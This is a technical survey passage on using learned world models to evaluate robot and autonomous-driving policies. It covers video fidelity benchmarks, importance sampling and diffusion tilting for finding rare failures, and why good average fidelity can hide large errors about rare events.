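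### Picture quality and faithfulness to actions

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called WMBench to find out what makes a world model reliable for testing policies. It contains 2,989 real episodes from eight kinds of task. People controlled the robot remotely in about half of them, and policies controlled it in the rest. The researchers compared seven video world models and also analysed entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. From those entries they took 324,000 simulated segments and linked 20 to 30 of them into each full episode, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. Human annotators gave each episode a score from 0 to 3:

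| Score | Does the outcome match the real episode? | Is the video of high quality? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |

The main conclusion is that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. One reason is that some measures of video quality can give high scores to poor simulations. A measure of background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a model can do well on it by generating a motionless video that ignores every action.

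Video that starts out good also gets worse over long rollouts. Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, had a typical pixel error more than twice as large in the last 8 seconds of a 40-second rollout as in the first 8. Another generator, Wan 2.1, stayed much closer to the real video when it had a memory that always included the first frame.

How the model receives the robot's actions also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the simulated arm followed the real arm's path, where higher is better. A version of Wan 2.1 with no action input scored 0.158. Feeding in the actions through cross-attention, a common way to connect a text prompt to an image, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movement as a map aligned with the image pixels raised it to 0.353.

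The competition data support the main conclusion less clearly. As a group, measures of visual fidelity had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.78. Part of this correlation arises because the scores depend partly on how good the video looks. An episode with the right outcome gets 3 if it looks good and 2 if it doesn't. Correlating each measure with the outcome alone would be a fairer test. Some of the visual measures also capture things that a policy needs, such as whether an object remains recognisable. *World-in-World* by Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently supports the main conclusion, having found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success at a task and that controllability mattered more.

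GigaWorld-1, the model that Ma and colleagues built from these findings, beats the strongest general-purpose generator by 14.9%, averaged over six video measures. One of these rates aesthetic quality, so the average doesn't show how often the model gets outcomes right. In the more relevant closed-loop tests, on tasks such as folding boxes and pouring out fries, GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones than those of models from the competition, which often overestimated success.

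The researchers also trained a vision-language model to do the scoring. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave exactly the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. But a one-level difference can be important, because whether a video scores 1 or 2 depends on whether the world model predicted the right outcome.

### Recent agreement with real robots

Some newer papers report correlations above 0.98. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes a test of eight general-purpose policies in 4,188 rollouts, with a correlation of 0.989 between the simulated results and RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. In the second test, the model received action sequences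 the policies had already produced, so its images couldn't influence the policies' next actions. This checks whether the model predicts the consequences of actions, but it leaves out the feedback that lets errors build up in a closed loop.

ProWorld was tested in a full closed loop, with three policies on four tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Each of the 12 data points is for one policy on one task, so a model could get a fairly high correlation just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

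Wang, Yan and colleagues were particularly concerned about missed grasps that the model turns into successful lifts, a kind of error that the benchmarks WorldFailBench and MiraBench also address. They added 71 hours of data from a conventional simulator, with many kinds of failure, to a training set of about 6,500 hours. If x is the real success rate in per cent, the line that best fits the simulated rate changed as follows:

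| Training data | Simulated success rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added failures | 0.76x + 18.4 | 0.93 |
| With the added failures | 0.82x + 10.5 | 0.95 |

The correlation hardly changed, but the simulated success rate of a policy that always fails fell from about 18% to 11%. On the improved line, a policy that always succeeds has a simulated success rate of only 92.5%. If the line is accurate at that extreme, a policy that fails once in 1,000 real attempts would fail about 75 times in 1,000 simulated ones. ProWorld can help developers choose between policies with clearly different success rates, but it can't measure the failure rate of a very reliable one.

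A world model that ranks known policies correctly may still misrank a new one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that this may happen when a simulator is tuned on familiar policies and the new policy reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Developers could check for this by including policies trained in very different ways, keeping all of those policies' data out of the world model's training, and seeing whether the ranking is still accurate.

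## Searching a learned model for rare failures

Even a perfectly accurate environment model would produce failures only as often as the real world does. Estimating a failure rate of 10^-6 to within 10% would take about 10^8 random draws, so testers steer the model towards dangerous scenarios. If they want a failure rate as well as examples of failures, they have to correct for this bias.

### Importance sampling

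Let q be the distribution that the tester actually samples from, known as the proposal, and let μ_θ be the failure probability under the model p_θ. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

μ_θ = Σ_x p_θ(x) 1_F(x) = Σ_x q(x) × [p_θ(x)/q(x)] × 1_F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from n draws X_1, …, X_n:

μ̂ = (1/n) × [w(X_1) 1_F(X_1) + … + w(X_n) 1_F(X_n)], where w(x) = p_θ(x)/q(x)

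If the proposal q produces a failure 1,000 times as often as p_θ does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives nonzero probability to every failure that can happen under p_θ.

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) gives the best possible proposal, p_θ(x) 1_F(x)/μ_θ. It samples only failures, in proportion to their probability under p_θ. Every draw has weight μ_θ, so a single draw gives the exact answer. However, writing down this proposal requires already knowing μ_θ.

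An imperfect proposal can still greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose μ_θ is 10^-6 and 10% of the draws from q are failures, again in their natural proportions. Each failure then has a weight of 10^-6/0.1 = 10^-5. If 92 of 900 draws fail, the estimate is 92/900 × 10^-5, or about 1.02 × 10^-6. Only the number of failures is random, so the relative variance with n draws is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n. A relative standard error of 10% requires 9/n = 0.01, or 900 draws instead of 10^8.

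### Missing half of the failures

Suppose that a car has a failure probability of 10^-6 at a roundabout, and that half of the failures are pulling out in front of a motorcycle hidden by rain and half are clipping a cyclist while leaving. If the search has found only the motorcycle failures, the sampling distribution q may produce them 10% of the time and almost never produce the cyclist failures. Each motorcycle failure then has a weight of 0.5 × 10^-6/0.1 = 5 × 10^-6, so 900 draws give an estimate of about 5 × 10^-7, with an error bar of only 10%. The estimate is half the true rate, and more draws would shrink the error bar without correcting it.

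A common safeguard is to take some of the draws from p_θ itself. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share 1 − α of the draws comes from p_θ, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Every failure can now occur, so the estimate is unbiased, but in a single test it will still usually be half the true rate. With α = 0.5, a test of 1,900 draws measures the motorcycle failures to within 10%, but only about one such test in 2,100 contains a cyclist failure, and in that test the estimate is about 1,000 times the true rate.

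Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper bound that allows for failures the draws may have missed. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results and c is the accepted chance of being wrong, then with probability at least 1 − c

μ_θ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/c)/n) + 7 ln(2/c)/(3(n − 1)(1 − α))

With 1,900 draws at the roundabout and c = 0.05, the last term alone is about 0.9%, or 9,000 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to a few in a million would take about ten million draws. A tester can therefore cut the number of draws from 10^8 to 900 only if they have some other reason to believe that the proposal covers every important kind of failure.

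Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that widely used search methods can badly underestimate failure probabilities without standard diagnostic checks revealing the error. Their method trains a neural network to draw a boundary around every failing situation, then estimates the probability of everything inside it. A crude network makes the estimate too high, which is safer than too low. But the guarantee that the estimate won't be too low requires that a failing situation stays a failure when every variable becomes more extreme. This is plausible for closing speed, but not for steering, since a sharper swerve may take the car clear of an obstacle.

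Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, measured the effect of missing some failure regions on a mathematical test problem with four separate regions and a total failure probability of 1.08 × 10^-5. Their proposal distribution is a mixture of components that training pushes apart so that they don't all settle on the same failures.

| Draws per training round | Relative error with two components | Relative error with four components |
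|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

The four regions are equally likely, so we would expect an error near 50% if two components covered one region each. Adding two more components helped far more than taking twenty times as many draws. Helal and Elvira knew they needed four components because they had designed the problem, but nobody knows how many separate ways a new car can fail.

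### Changing a few manoeuvres

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to test a complete driving system on a simulated highway, and needed 2 to 20 times less computation than random sampling would. At that speed-up, estimating a failure rate of 10^-6 would still take at least five million draws. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues combined broad exploration with a search that follows the gradient of a safety measure towards failure. They used this method to compare two learned navigation systems.

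Importance sampling is hard to use on long simulations with many vehicles because the weights multiply. Suppose altering one driver's choice gives a weight whose mean square is 1.1, where 1 would mean no change. After five independent alterations, the mean square is about 1.6. In the earlier roundabout example, eight drivers make 320 choices in 20 seconds, and altering all of them independently raises the mean square to about 2 × 10^13. The number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to the mean square, so a proposal should alter as few choices as possible.

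*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment* that starts from highway traffic based on counts of human manoeuvres. At each step, for every manoeuvre each nearby vehicle could make, the software multiplies the probability that a human would make it by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The vehicle whose products have the highest sum becomes the adversary for that step. The software draws the adversary's next manoeuvre partly from the ordinary human frequencies and partly from a distribution that favours manoeuvres with high products. The other vehicles drive normally. The software altered about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made near the tested car.

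Predicting whether a manoeuvre will lead to a crash requires predicting how the tested car will react. Feng and colleagues used a simple driving model as a stand-in for the car. A poor stand-in usually just slows the test, but it can also make the test miss failures. When Yang and colleagues simulated overtaking with a proposal based on a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the tested car, their estimate did not converge to the true crash rate, because the proposal rarely produced situations in which only the tested car would crash. They solved this by using three stand-ins with normal, aggressive and cautious styles, then sped up the test by adjusting the mixture to each car.

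The table shows how many simulated tests each study needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Study and tested car | Ordinary traffic | Steered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, rule-based car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| Feng and colleagues, car trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, rule-based car | 123 million | 2.78 million | 44 |
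| Yang and colleagues, car trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 3.67 million | 43 |

The speed-ups differ by a factor of more than 100, so a figure from one type of traffic is a poor guide to another. Feng and colleagues also compared the reweighted rates of five crash types with the rates in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two sets of rates agreed within the margin of error. This is the right check for missed failures, but it requires running the slow test as well. The slow test took about 65 hours on 500 processor cores for the second car, using simple positions and speeds. It would rarely be practical with a world model that generates camera images.

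### Tilting a diffusion model

Feng and colleagues' vehicles choose among 33 manoeuvres, so the software can list the probability of each one. A diffusion model that generates a whole scenario at once has no such list. DiffTilt, which Khandait and colleagues published in July 2026, steers the model with a score S(x, y) that should be higher in more dangerous cases. Here x is the input, such as a series of driving commands, and y is the resulting behaviour of the system. The proposal is the tilted density

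q_β(x, y) = p_θ(x, y) exp(β S(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βS) under p_θ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the tilt. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 5 a case that scores one point more than another becomes about 148 times as likely relative to it. To sample from this density, DiffTilt nudges each denoising step in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

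Many other proposals would also raise the average score. Khandait and colleagues prove that exponential tilting does so with the smallest possible change to the model, as measured by KL divergence. This follows from an identity that holds for any distribution q:

KL(q ‖ p_θ) = KL(q ‖ q_β) + β E_q[S] − ln Z

The last two terms are the same for every distribution with the same average score as q_β, and KL(q ‖ q_β) is zero only when q is q_β. Distributions with a higher average score have a larger second term. The tilted distribution q_β is therefore the closest to the learned one among all distributions whose average score is at least as high. If the score were 1 for every failure and 0 for everything else, β = 11.6 would give the same proposal as the worked example, with failures in 10% of draws.

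Khandait and colleagues also argue for tilting x and y together. Suppose that failures occur only from one starting situation in 1,000, and then only in one of every 1,000 ways that events can unfold. The failure probability is then 10^-6. A tester who always starts from the dangerous situation, but lets events unfold naturally, still sees a failure only once in 1,000 runs. Tilting the joint distribution makes the dangerous developments more likely too. Feng and colleagues' method also makes them more likely, by altering what other drivers do during the run. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not apply when the input completely determines the outcome, because a dangerous input then always leads to failure.

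Tilting raises the share of failures if failures tend to score higher than non-failures, meaning that for every threshold, a failure is at least as likely as a non-failure to score above it. This condition applies to failures as a group, so some kinds of failure can still become rarer. A score that measures only the distance to other vehicles may rank most collisions correctly but give an ordinary value to a car that drives into a flooded underpass. Tilting then makes that failure rarer than in the original model, because higher-scoring cases take up more of the total probability.

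Khandait and colleagues note that strong tilting can also magnify errors in the model. Suppose real failures have a probability of 10^-6, and the model also produces an impossible event, such as a car appearing out of nowhere, with a probability of 10^-9. If the impossible event scores one point higher and β is 10, tilting makes it about 22 times as common as the real failures. Engineers would have to discard about 96% of the apparent failures.

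DiffTilt learns its score as it goes. It generates candidates, runs one of them in a conventional simulator, and retrains the score on the result. On standard benchmarks, Khandait and colleagues compared it with FReaK, an existing search method that approximates the system with simpler equations:

- For an automatic transmission, FReaK violated all ten requirements in every run. DiffTilt never violated three of them. Two of those three concern gear changes, where many inputs receive the same score and the search has no direction to follow.
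- For a requirement that five cars in a convoy keep their distance, DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations on average and FReaK about 110.
- For a tractor-trailer that had to reach a goal position, DiffTilt succeeded in every run of all six layouts. FReaK succeeded in only some runs of four layouts.

These results show that tilting can search efficiently, particularly when the requirement extends over a long time. They don't test the argument about multiplied rarities, because the input determines the outcome in these systems. They also don't involve learned traffic or estimate a failure probability.

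### Stress-testing a commercial truck

Researchers usually demonstrate such methods on simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applies two of them to the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and noise shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be.

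Warner and colleagues assume a noise distribution rather than learning one from sensor recordings. They use a bell curve whose standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They intend it as the largest error a safety specification would allow.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the noise at each moment. The agent's reward includes the log-probability of the noise, so it should prefer more likely noise. If a run ends without a collision, the agent is penalized, and the penalty grows with the smallest distance between the truck and another vehicle during the run.

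Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) instead trains a diffusion model to produce whole noise sequences. It simulates random sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle, and retrains the model on those. It then repeats the process with new samples from the model. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the method and tested it on five problems with up to 1,200 dimensions, where its samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those of earlier methods.

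After training, the methods gave these results on the truck:

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | none found | none found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

AST's failures are far less likely to happen than those found by DiFS, although AST looks 30 times as effective. The gap in log-probability is more than 1,000, so even allowing for runs of different lengths, AST's noise would practically never arise from the assumed distribution. AST also showed mode collapse, with nearly every failure following the same pattern. DiFS found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and involved noise about as likely as that in ordinary random runs. In four of its nine collisions, stopping would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which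 the truck cannot do. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

A high failure rate can occur alongside poor coverage in other systems too. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simpler distribution to the most dangerous samples.

In one scenario of that 2025 study, the cross-entropy method produced collisions at least as often as the diffusion model, but it rarely sampled the failures at two edges of the true distribution and sampled a rare kind in the middle far too often. The researchers could see this by comparing its failures with those found by ordinary random sampling. They could not make this comparison for the truck, because random sampling produced no failures there.

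The outcome of a search also depends on its settings. When Warner and colleagues raised AST's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 in a preliminary test, the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 96% to 3%. A tester who tried only the higher rate might have greatly overestimated the planner's robustness.

To help engineers fix the faults, Warner and colleagues grouped AST's noise sequences into three typical patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried, which suggests that they reflect real weaknesses in the planner, at least in simulation.

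### Discovery and estimation

Some generators are designed only to find failures. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, describe one from the self-driving company Waabi. A variational autoencoder first learns to compress traffic scenarios into latents. A flow-matching network then learns to move the latents of ordinary scenarios into the region of dangerous ones. Engineers can stop the movement partway to get a less dangerous scenario.

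The researchers had only about 500 dangerous scenarios from real driving logs, so they added about 10,000 simulated ones in which a vehicle cuts in or brakes hard. They compared the generator with STRIVE, which searches for behaviour that makes other vehicles hit the tested car. A near miss here means the time to collision fell below 3 seconds but no collision occurred.

| Generator | Near misses | Collisions |
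|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% |
| Waabi's generator | 45.8% | 1.6% |

Waabi's generator produces many more useful tests than STRIVE, and its trajectories were closer to the recorded ones. But the 1.6% is not a crash rate, because the researchers chose how much danger to put into the training data. The generator is also likely to miss dangers unlike the cut-ins and hard braking that dominate those data.

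These limits are acceptable when searching for failures because engineers can check each failure separately. DiffTilt sends only the input x to the simulator, which calculates the outcome itself, so a wrong prediction by the diffusion model wastes a simulation but can't create a false failure in the simulator. Engineers can then repeat the case with the real vehicle on a test track. If the vehicle fails again, the fault is real, even if the model that suggested the case is crude.

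To estimate a rate, the tester must also know the weights, and for DiffTilt these contain the unknown Z. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes it:

μ̂ = Σ_i 1_F(X_i) exp(−β S(X_i)) / Σ_i exp(−β S(X_i))

This works only if the tilted samples still include enough safe cases. If β is so large that every sample fails, the formula gives a failure probability of 1, whatever the true rate. The nudged denoising steps also sample the tilted density only approximately, which adds an error that the formula doesn't correct.

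Even with perfect weights and no missed failures, importance sampling recovers only μ_θ, which can differ greatly from the failure rate in the world. For example, the truck's noise distribution treats the error at each time step as independent, so the chance that the error exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction for ten steps in a row is about one in 100 million. If dirt on a sensor makes the same error persist for all ten steps, the chance is about 16%. Warner and colleagues found that a collision in this scenario requires noise with a sustained bias to the left, which a sensor could have while keeping every error within its specification. This weakens their argument that a sensor whose errors are no larger than the specification allows should be at least as safe as their simulations suggest.

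## Why good average fidelity can hide large errors about rare events

The gap between the model's failure probability μ_θ and the real one, μ, can't exceed the total variation distance between p_θ and p. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of situations A:

TV(p, p_θ) = max_A |p(A) − p_θ(A)| = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − p_θ(x)|

The failure set F is one possible choice of A, so

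|μ − μ_θ| ≤ TV(p, p_θ)

A total variation of 0.01 would be remarkably low for a traffic model. But if μ_θ is 10^-6, the bound then shows only that the real failure rate is between zero and about 1%, which is 10,000 times the estimate. If the real rate is 10^-6, guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of it would take a total variation of 10^-7 or less. The estimate may still be right, because a model can be badly wrong about the colours of cars and exactly right about collisions, but the tester can't determine this from the bound.

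### A tenfold error that validation would miss

Suppose μ is 10^-6, and a model gives every failure a tenth of its true probability but is otherwise perfect. Probabilities must add up to one, so the model spreads the missing probability over the safe situations in proportion:

p_θ(x) = p(x)/10 if x lies in F

p_θ(x) = p(x) × (1 − μ/10)/(1 − μ) otherwise

Compared with a perfect model, its average log-likelihood on real data is lower by the KL divergence. A share μ of real situations are failures and the rest are safe, so

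KL(p ‖ p_θ) = μ ln 10 + (1 − μ) ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − μ/10)]

Each failure costs the model ln 10, or about 2.303 nats, the unit of log-likelihood when the logarithms are natural. For small μ, ln(1 − μ) is almost exactly −μ, so the second term is about −μ + μ/10 = −0.9μ. It is negative because the model gives safe situations slightly too much probability. Adding the terms gives

KL(p ‖ p_θ) ≈ (2.303 − 0.9)μ ≈ 1.4 × 10^-6 nats per sample

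A validation set of 100,000 situations has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. When it contains none, the flawed model scores slightly better than a perfect one. Even if the two models were compared directly, the gap between their scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 11 million samples, which would include about 11 failures.

Developers have no perfect model to compare with, only an average log-likelihood that varies from one validation set to another. If the log-likelihoods of individual situations have a standard deviation of just 1 nat, the average over a million of them has a standard error of 0.001 nats, about 700 times the loss from the wrong failure rate. A developer would also prefer this model to a rival with the right failure rate if this model gained 0.001 nats by predicting the texture of the road better.

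If the model multiplies the failure probability by another factor r, the same derivation gives a loss of about μ(r − 1 − ln r).

| Failure probability in the model | Average loss per sample (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 3.6 × 10^-6 |
| 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-6 |
| 5 × 10^-7 | 1.9 × 10^-7 |
| 2 × 10^-6 | 3.1 × 10^-7 |
| 10^-5 | 6.7 × 10^-6 |

Other measures of average fidelity don't help much. In the tenfold example, the total variation distance between the model and reality is 0.9μ, or 9 × 10^-7. If a score gives each situation a number between 0 and 1, its averages over the model's samples and over real situations can differ by at most that amount.

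### What trained models do in the tails

*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) notes that the same problem arises during training, since developers typically train generative models to fit the bulk of a distribution and rare events have little influence on the result.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the resulting error under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a diffusion model on about 160 million fresh samples from a mixture of seven two-dimensional bell curves, for which they could calculate every true probability. They then drew 216 million samples from the model and counted how often one coordinate exceeded each of four thresholds.

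| True probability | Probability in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6.88 × 10^-3 | 7.13 × 10^-3 | +3.7% |
| 1.28 × 10^-3 | 1.38 × 10^-3 | +8.1% |
| 1.62 × 10^-4 | 1.87 × 10^-4 | +15.3% |
| 1.40 × 10^-5 | 1.72 × 10^-5 | +22.9% |

The error grew steadily as events became rarer, even though about 2,300 training samples must have exceeded the last threshold. An error of 23% would be tolerable in most safety tests, and in this case it would make a system look more dangerous than it is. But a traffic or video model has to learn far more than two dimensions, often from recordings with hardly any crashes.

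The sampler can also introduce error. When Subedi and colleagues replaced the learned network with the exact score and took only ten denoising steps, the error at the last threshold ranged from −35% to +257%, depending on the numerical method and the spacing of the steps. With 1,000 steps, it was below 1%. Developers who reduce the number of steps to make a world model run faster should recheck its accuracy on rare events, even if the images look the same.

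In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Doubling a threshold from 5 to 10 standard deviations cuts the probability of exceeding it from about 3 × 10^-7 to 8 × 10^-24 under a bell curve, but only by a factor of eight under a power law with exponent 3. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that standard diffusion and flow-matching models, which start from bell-curve noise, fail to capture heavy tails.

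Tail estimates can also change during training. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) evens out this variation by combining samples from several checkpoints, the versions of a network that developers save during training. It can't remove an error that all the checkpoints share. Comparing checkpoints is still an easy test. If two of them have the same validation loss but failure rates that differ by a factor of three, validation loss is not a reliable guide to the failure rate.

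All these errors can occur even if the training data are a fair sample of p, and driving data often aren't. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data consist almost entirely of interactions that ended safely. Suppose one close encounter in 100 at a roundabout ends in a crash, but the training set contains only the other 99. The model learns that close encounters always end well, and more recordings selected in the same way won't correct that error.

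### Small errors over many steps

The total variation can grow with every step of a rollout. Suppose that after any possible history, the model's distribution for the next step is within a total variation of δ of the real one. We can then pair a real run with a simulated one so that, as long as they have been identical so far, they stay identical at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. They remain identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. The total variation between whole runs is therefore at most

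1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ Tδ

A 20-second run at ten steps a second has 200 steps. If δ is 0.001, the simpler bound allows a total variation of up to 0.2, so the failure probability could be wrong by as much as 20 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10^-7 would require a δ of 5 × 10^-10 or smaller.

This is a worst case, and many errors are harmless, such as a slightly wrong speed for a car that is driving away. But the calculation assumes that δ holds after any history, whereas developers measure one-step errors on recordings. In a closed loop, a small error can put a simulated car in a slightly unusual position. The policy then reacts in a way the recorded driver never needed to, and the model makes its next prediction from a state even less like the data. Yan and colleagues add that one vehicle's unrealistic behaviour spreads to the vehicles that interact with it.

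Suppose a model is wrong at one step in 1,000 while a run stays in familiar states, but the first error takes the run into unfamiliar states, where every later prediction is wrong too. A 200-step run would then have about 19 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if the run always returned to familiar states after an error. A 400-step run would average about 70.

### New software fails in different situations

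Because each policy π has its own failure set F_π, the model's error also depends on the policy:

μ_θ(π) − μ(π) = Σ_{x in F_π} [p_θ(x) − p(x)]

Checking the model against real results for one policy shows only how well it predicts that policy's failures. The next policy may fail where the model is wrong, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of an odd manoeuvre. Ordinary debugging makes this more likely, because engineers mostly fix the failures that appear in the model.

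Suppose a car fails once in a million situations. The model produces most kinds of failure at the right rate but makes the others ten times too rare. The engineers fix 90% of the failures of the well-modelled kinds and none of the failures that the model makes too rare.

| Failures per million situations | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures of well-modelled kinds | 0.80 | 0.08 |
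| Real failures of the other kinds | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All real failures | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| All failures in the model | 0.82 | 0.10 |

For the old software, the model's estimate is 18% too low, an error that few real tests could detect. For the new software, it is 64% too low, although the model hasn't changed. The fixes made the car 3.6 times safer, but in the model it looks 8.2 times safer.

### Policies that exploit the model's errors

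Using a model to choose the best of many candidates makes the estimate even more optimistic. Suppose 100 versions of the software are equally safe in reality, and the model's estimates of their failure rates scatter around the true rate, typically by a factor of two in either direction and independently for each version. The version with the lowest estimate will typically look five or six times safer than it is.

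Training a policy inside the model is a much more thorough search than comparing 100 versions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy performs better than another in the model but worse in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that can vary continuously, the paper proves that every model is exploitable unless the ranking of all policies is exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all policies perform equally well in the model or in reality.

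The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its performance in reality and in the model. If a change improves performance in the model but worsens it in reality, the new policy ranks above the old one in the model and below it in reality. A model avoids this only if every change that improves performance in one also improves it in the other. The theorem also covers nearly optimal policies, so considering only those doesn't help.

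The reversals could be too small to matter, or too hard for training to find. The paper also limits their size when the one-step total variation is at most δ for every state and action. If δ is 0.001, the effective horizon is 200 steps and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total reward can reach 200. The theorem then rules out only reversals of more than about 33 points in both reality and the model, which doesn't help in choosing between two cars that both complete nearly every trip safely.

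In robot experiments, policies trained in world models have exploited the models' errors but also improved on real tasks. In several fine-tuning runs, *PlayWorld* (2026) found that policies chose actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality but earned high rewards in the video world model. The resulting policies still often worked well on the real robot. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained the same initial policy in two versions of a world model, the original and one with improved physical dynamics. Averaged over four real tasks, the success rate rose by 8 percentage points with the original version and by 20 with the improved one.

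These experiments measured task success, which a policy can improve a lot by using a model that is mostly right. A small share of exploited errors matters more when the aim is a failure rate of one in a million. In their survey of robot manipulation, Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

Some methods try to limit the harm from these errors during training. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to simulated actions whose predicted results look heavily hallucinated. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

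Using the same model for training and testing is especially risky. If the simulated drivers always slow down when someone pulls out, a policy trained with them learns to pull out abruptly. Testing it in the same model then produces no collisions, even with new random seeds and starting scenes.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. Using a second model for testing helps less if both models learned from the same recordings. If each model lacks 10% of failure types for unrelated reasons, a failure type has only a 1% chance of being absent from both, but if those types are missing because the recordings lack them, both models miss the same 10%.

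### Ways to improve the tail

The total variation bound allows p_θ to be any distribution, but developers can build in knowledge, such as physics, that still holds where data are scarce. At constant braking force, stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so an engineer who has measured it at 30 miles an hour can predict that it will be four times as long at 60. This assumes that the equations and their parameters are right, and Wang and colleagues note in the manipulation survey that friction, contact and material properties are hard to identify from images alone. Physics also can't be used to work out how often people do certain things, such as look at their phones while driving.

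A rare event may be an unusual combination of common parts. Suppose a crash requires poor visibility, a slippery road and a driver who brakes late, and each occurs in one in 100 situations. A set of 10,000 recordings would contain about 100 examples of each, but probably no example of all three together. If the three are independent, a model can learn them separately and combine them to get the right probability, one in a million.

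Poor visibility and slippery roads probably aren't independent, because rain causes both. If half of the situations with poor visibility also have a slippery road, the combination is 50 times as common as it would be if the two were independent. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li and colleagues criticise simulators for nearly always randomising physical conditions independently. Recombination therefore assumes that the model has learned how the parts depend on each other, including in combinations it has rarely or never seen.

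A model can also have all the parts of a rare event but combine them too rarely. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave four video generators footage of real mishaps, such as falls and spills, up to the point where they became unavoidable. The best generator continued with the real event in only 14.0% of clips. This rose to 62.2% when the prompt included a warning that a language model had written from the same opening footage. That generator could evidently produce many of the mishaps but gave them far too little probability. The other three reached at most 19.4% with the warning, so they may lack some of the parts or not follow such prompts well.

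Another remedy is to add data about failures. *ReSim* (2025) adds simulated drives with randomly chosen steering and speed, because recordings of human driving contain few bad manoeuvres. *SAFER* (2026) lets partly trained agents fail in simulation and has an expert label every state they visit. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds videos of real accidents to routine driving data. Each approach relies on the added failures resembling those the tested system will meet, and simulated failures also carry over the simulator's errors.

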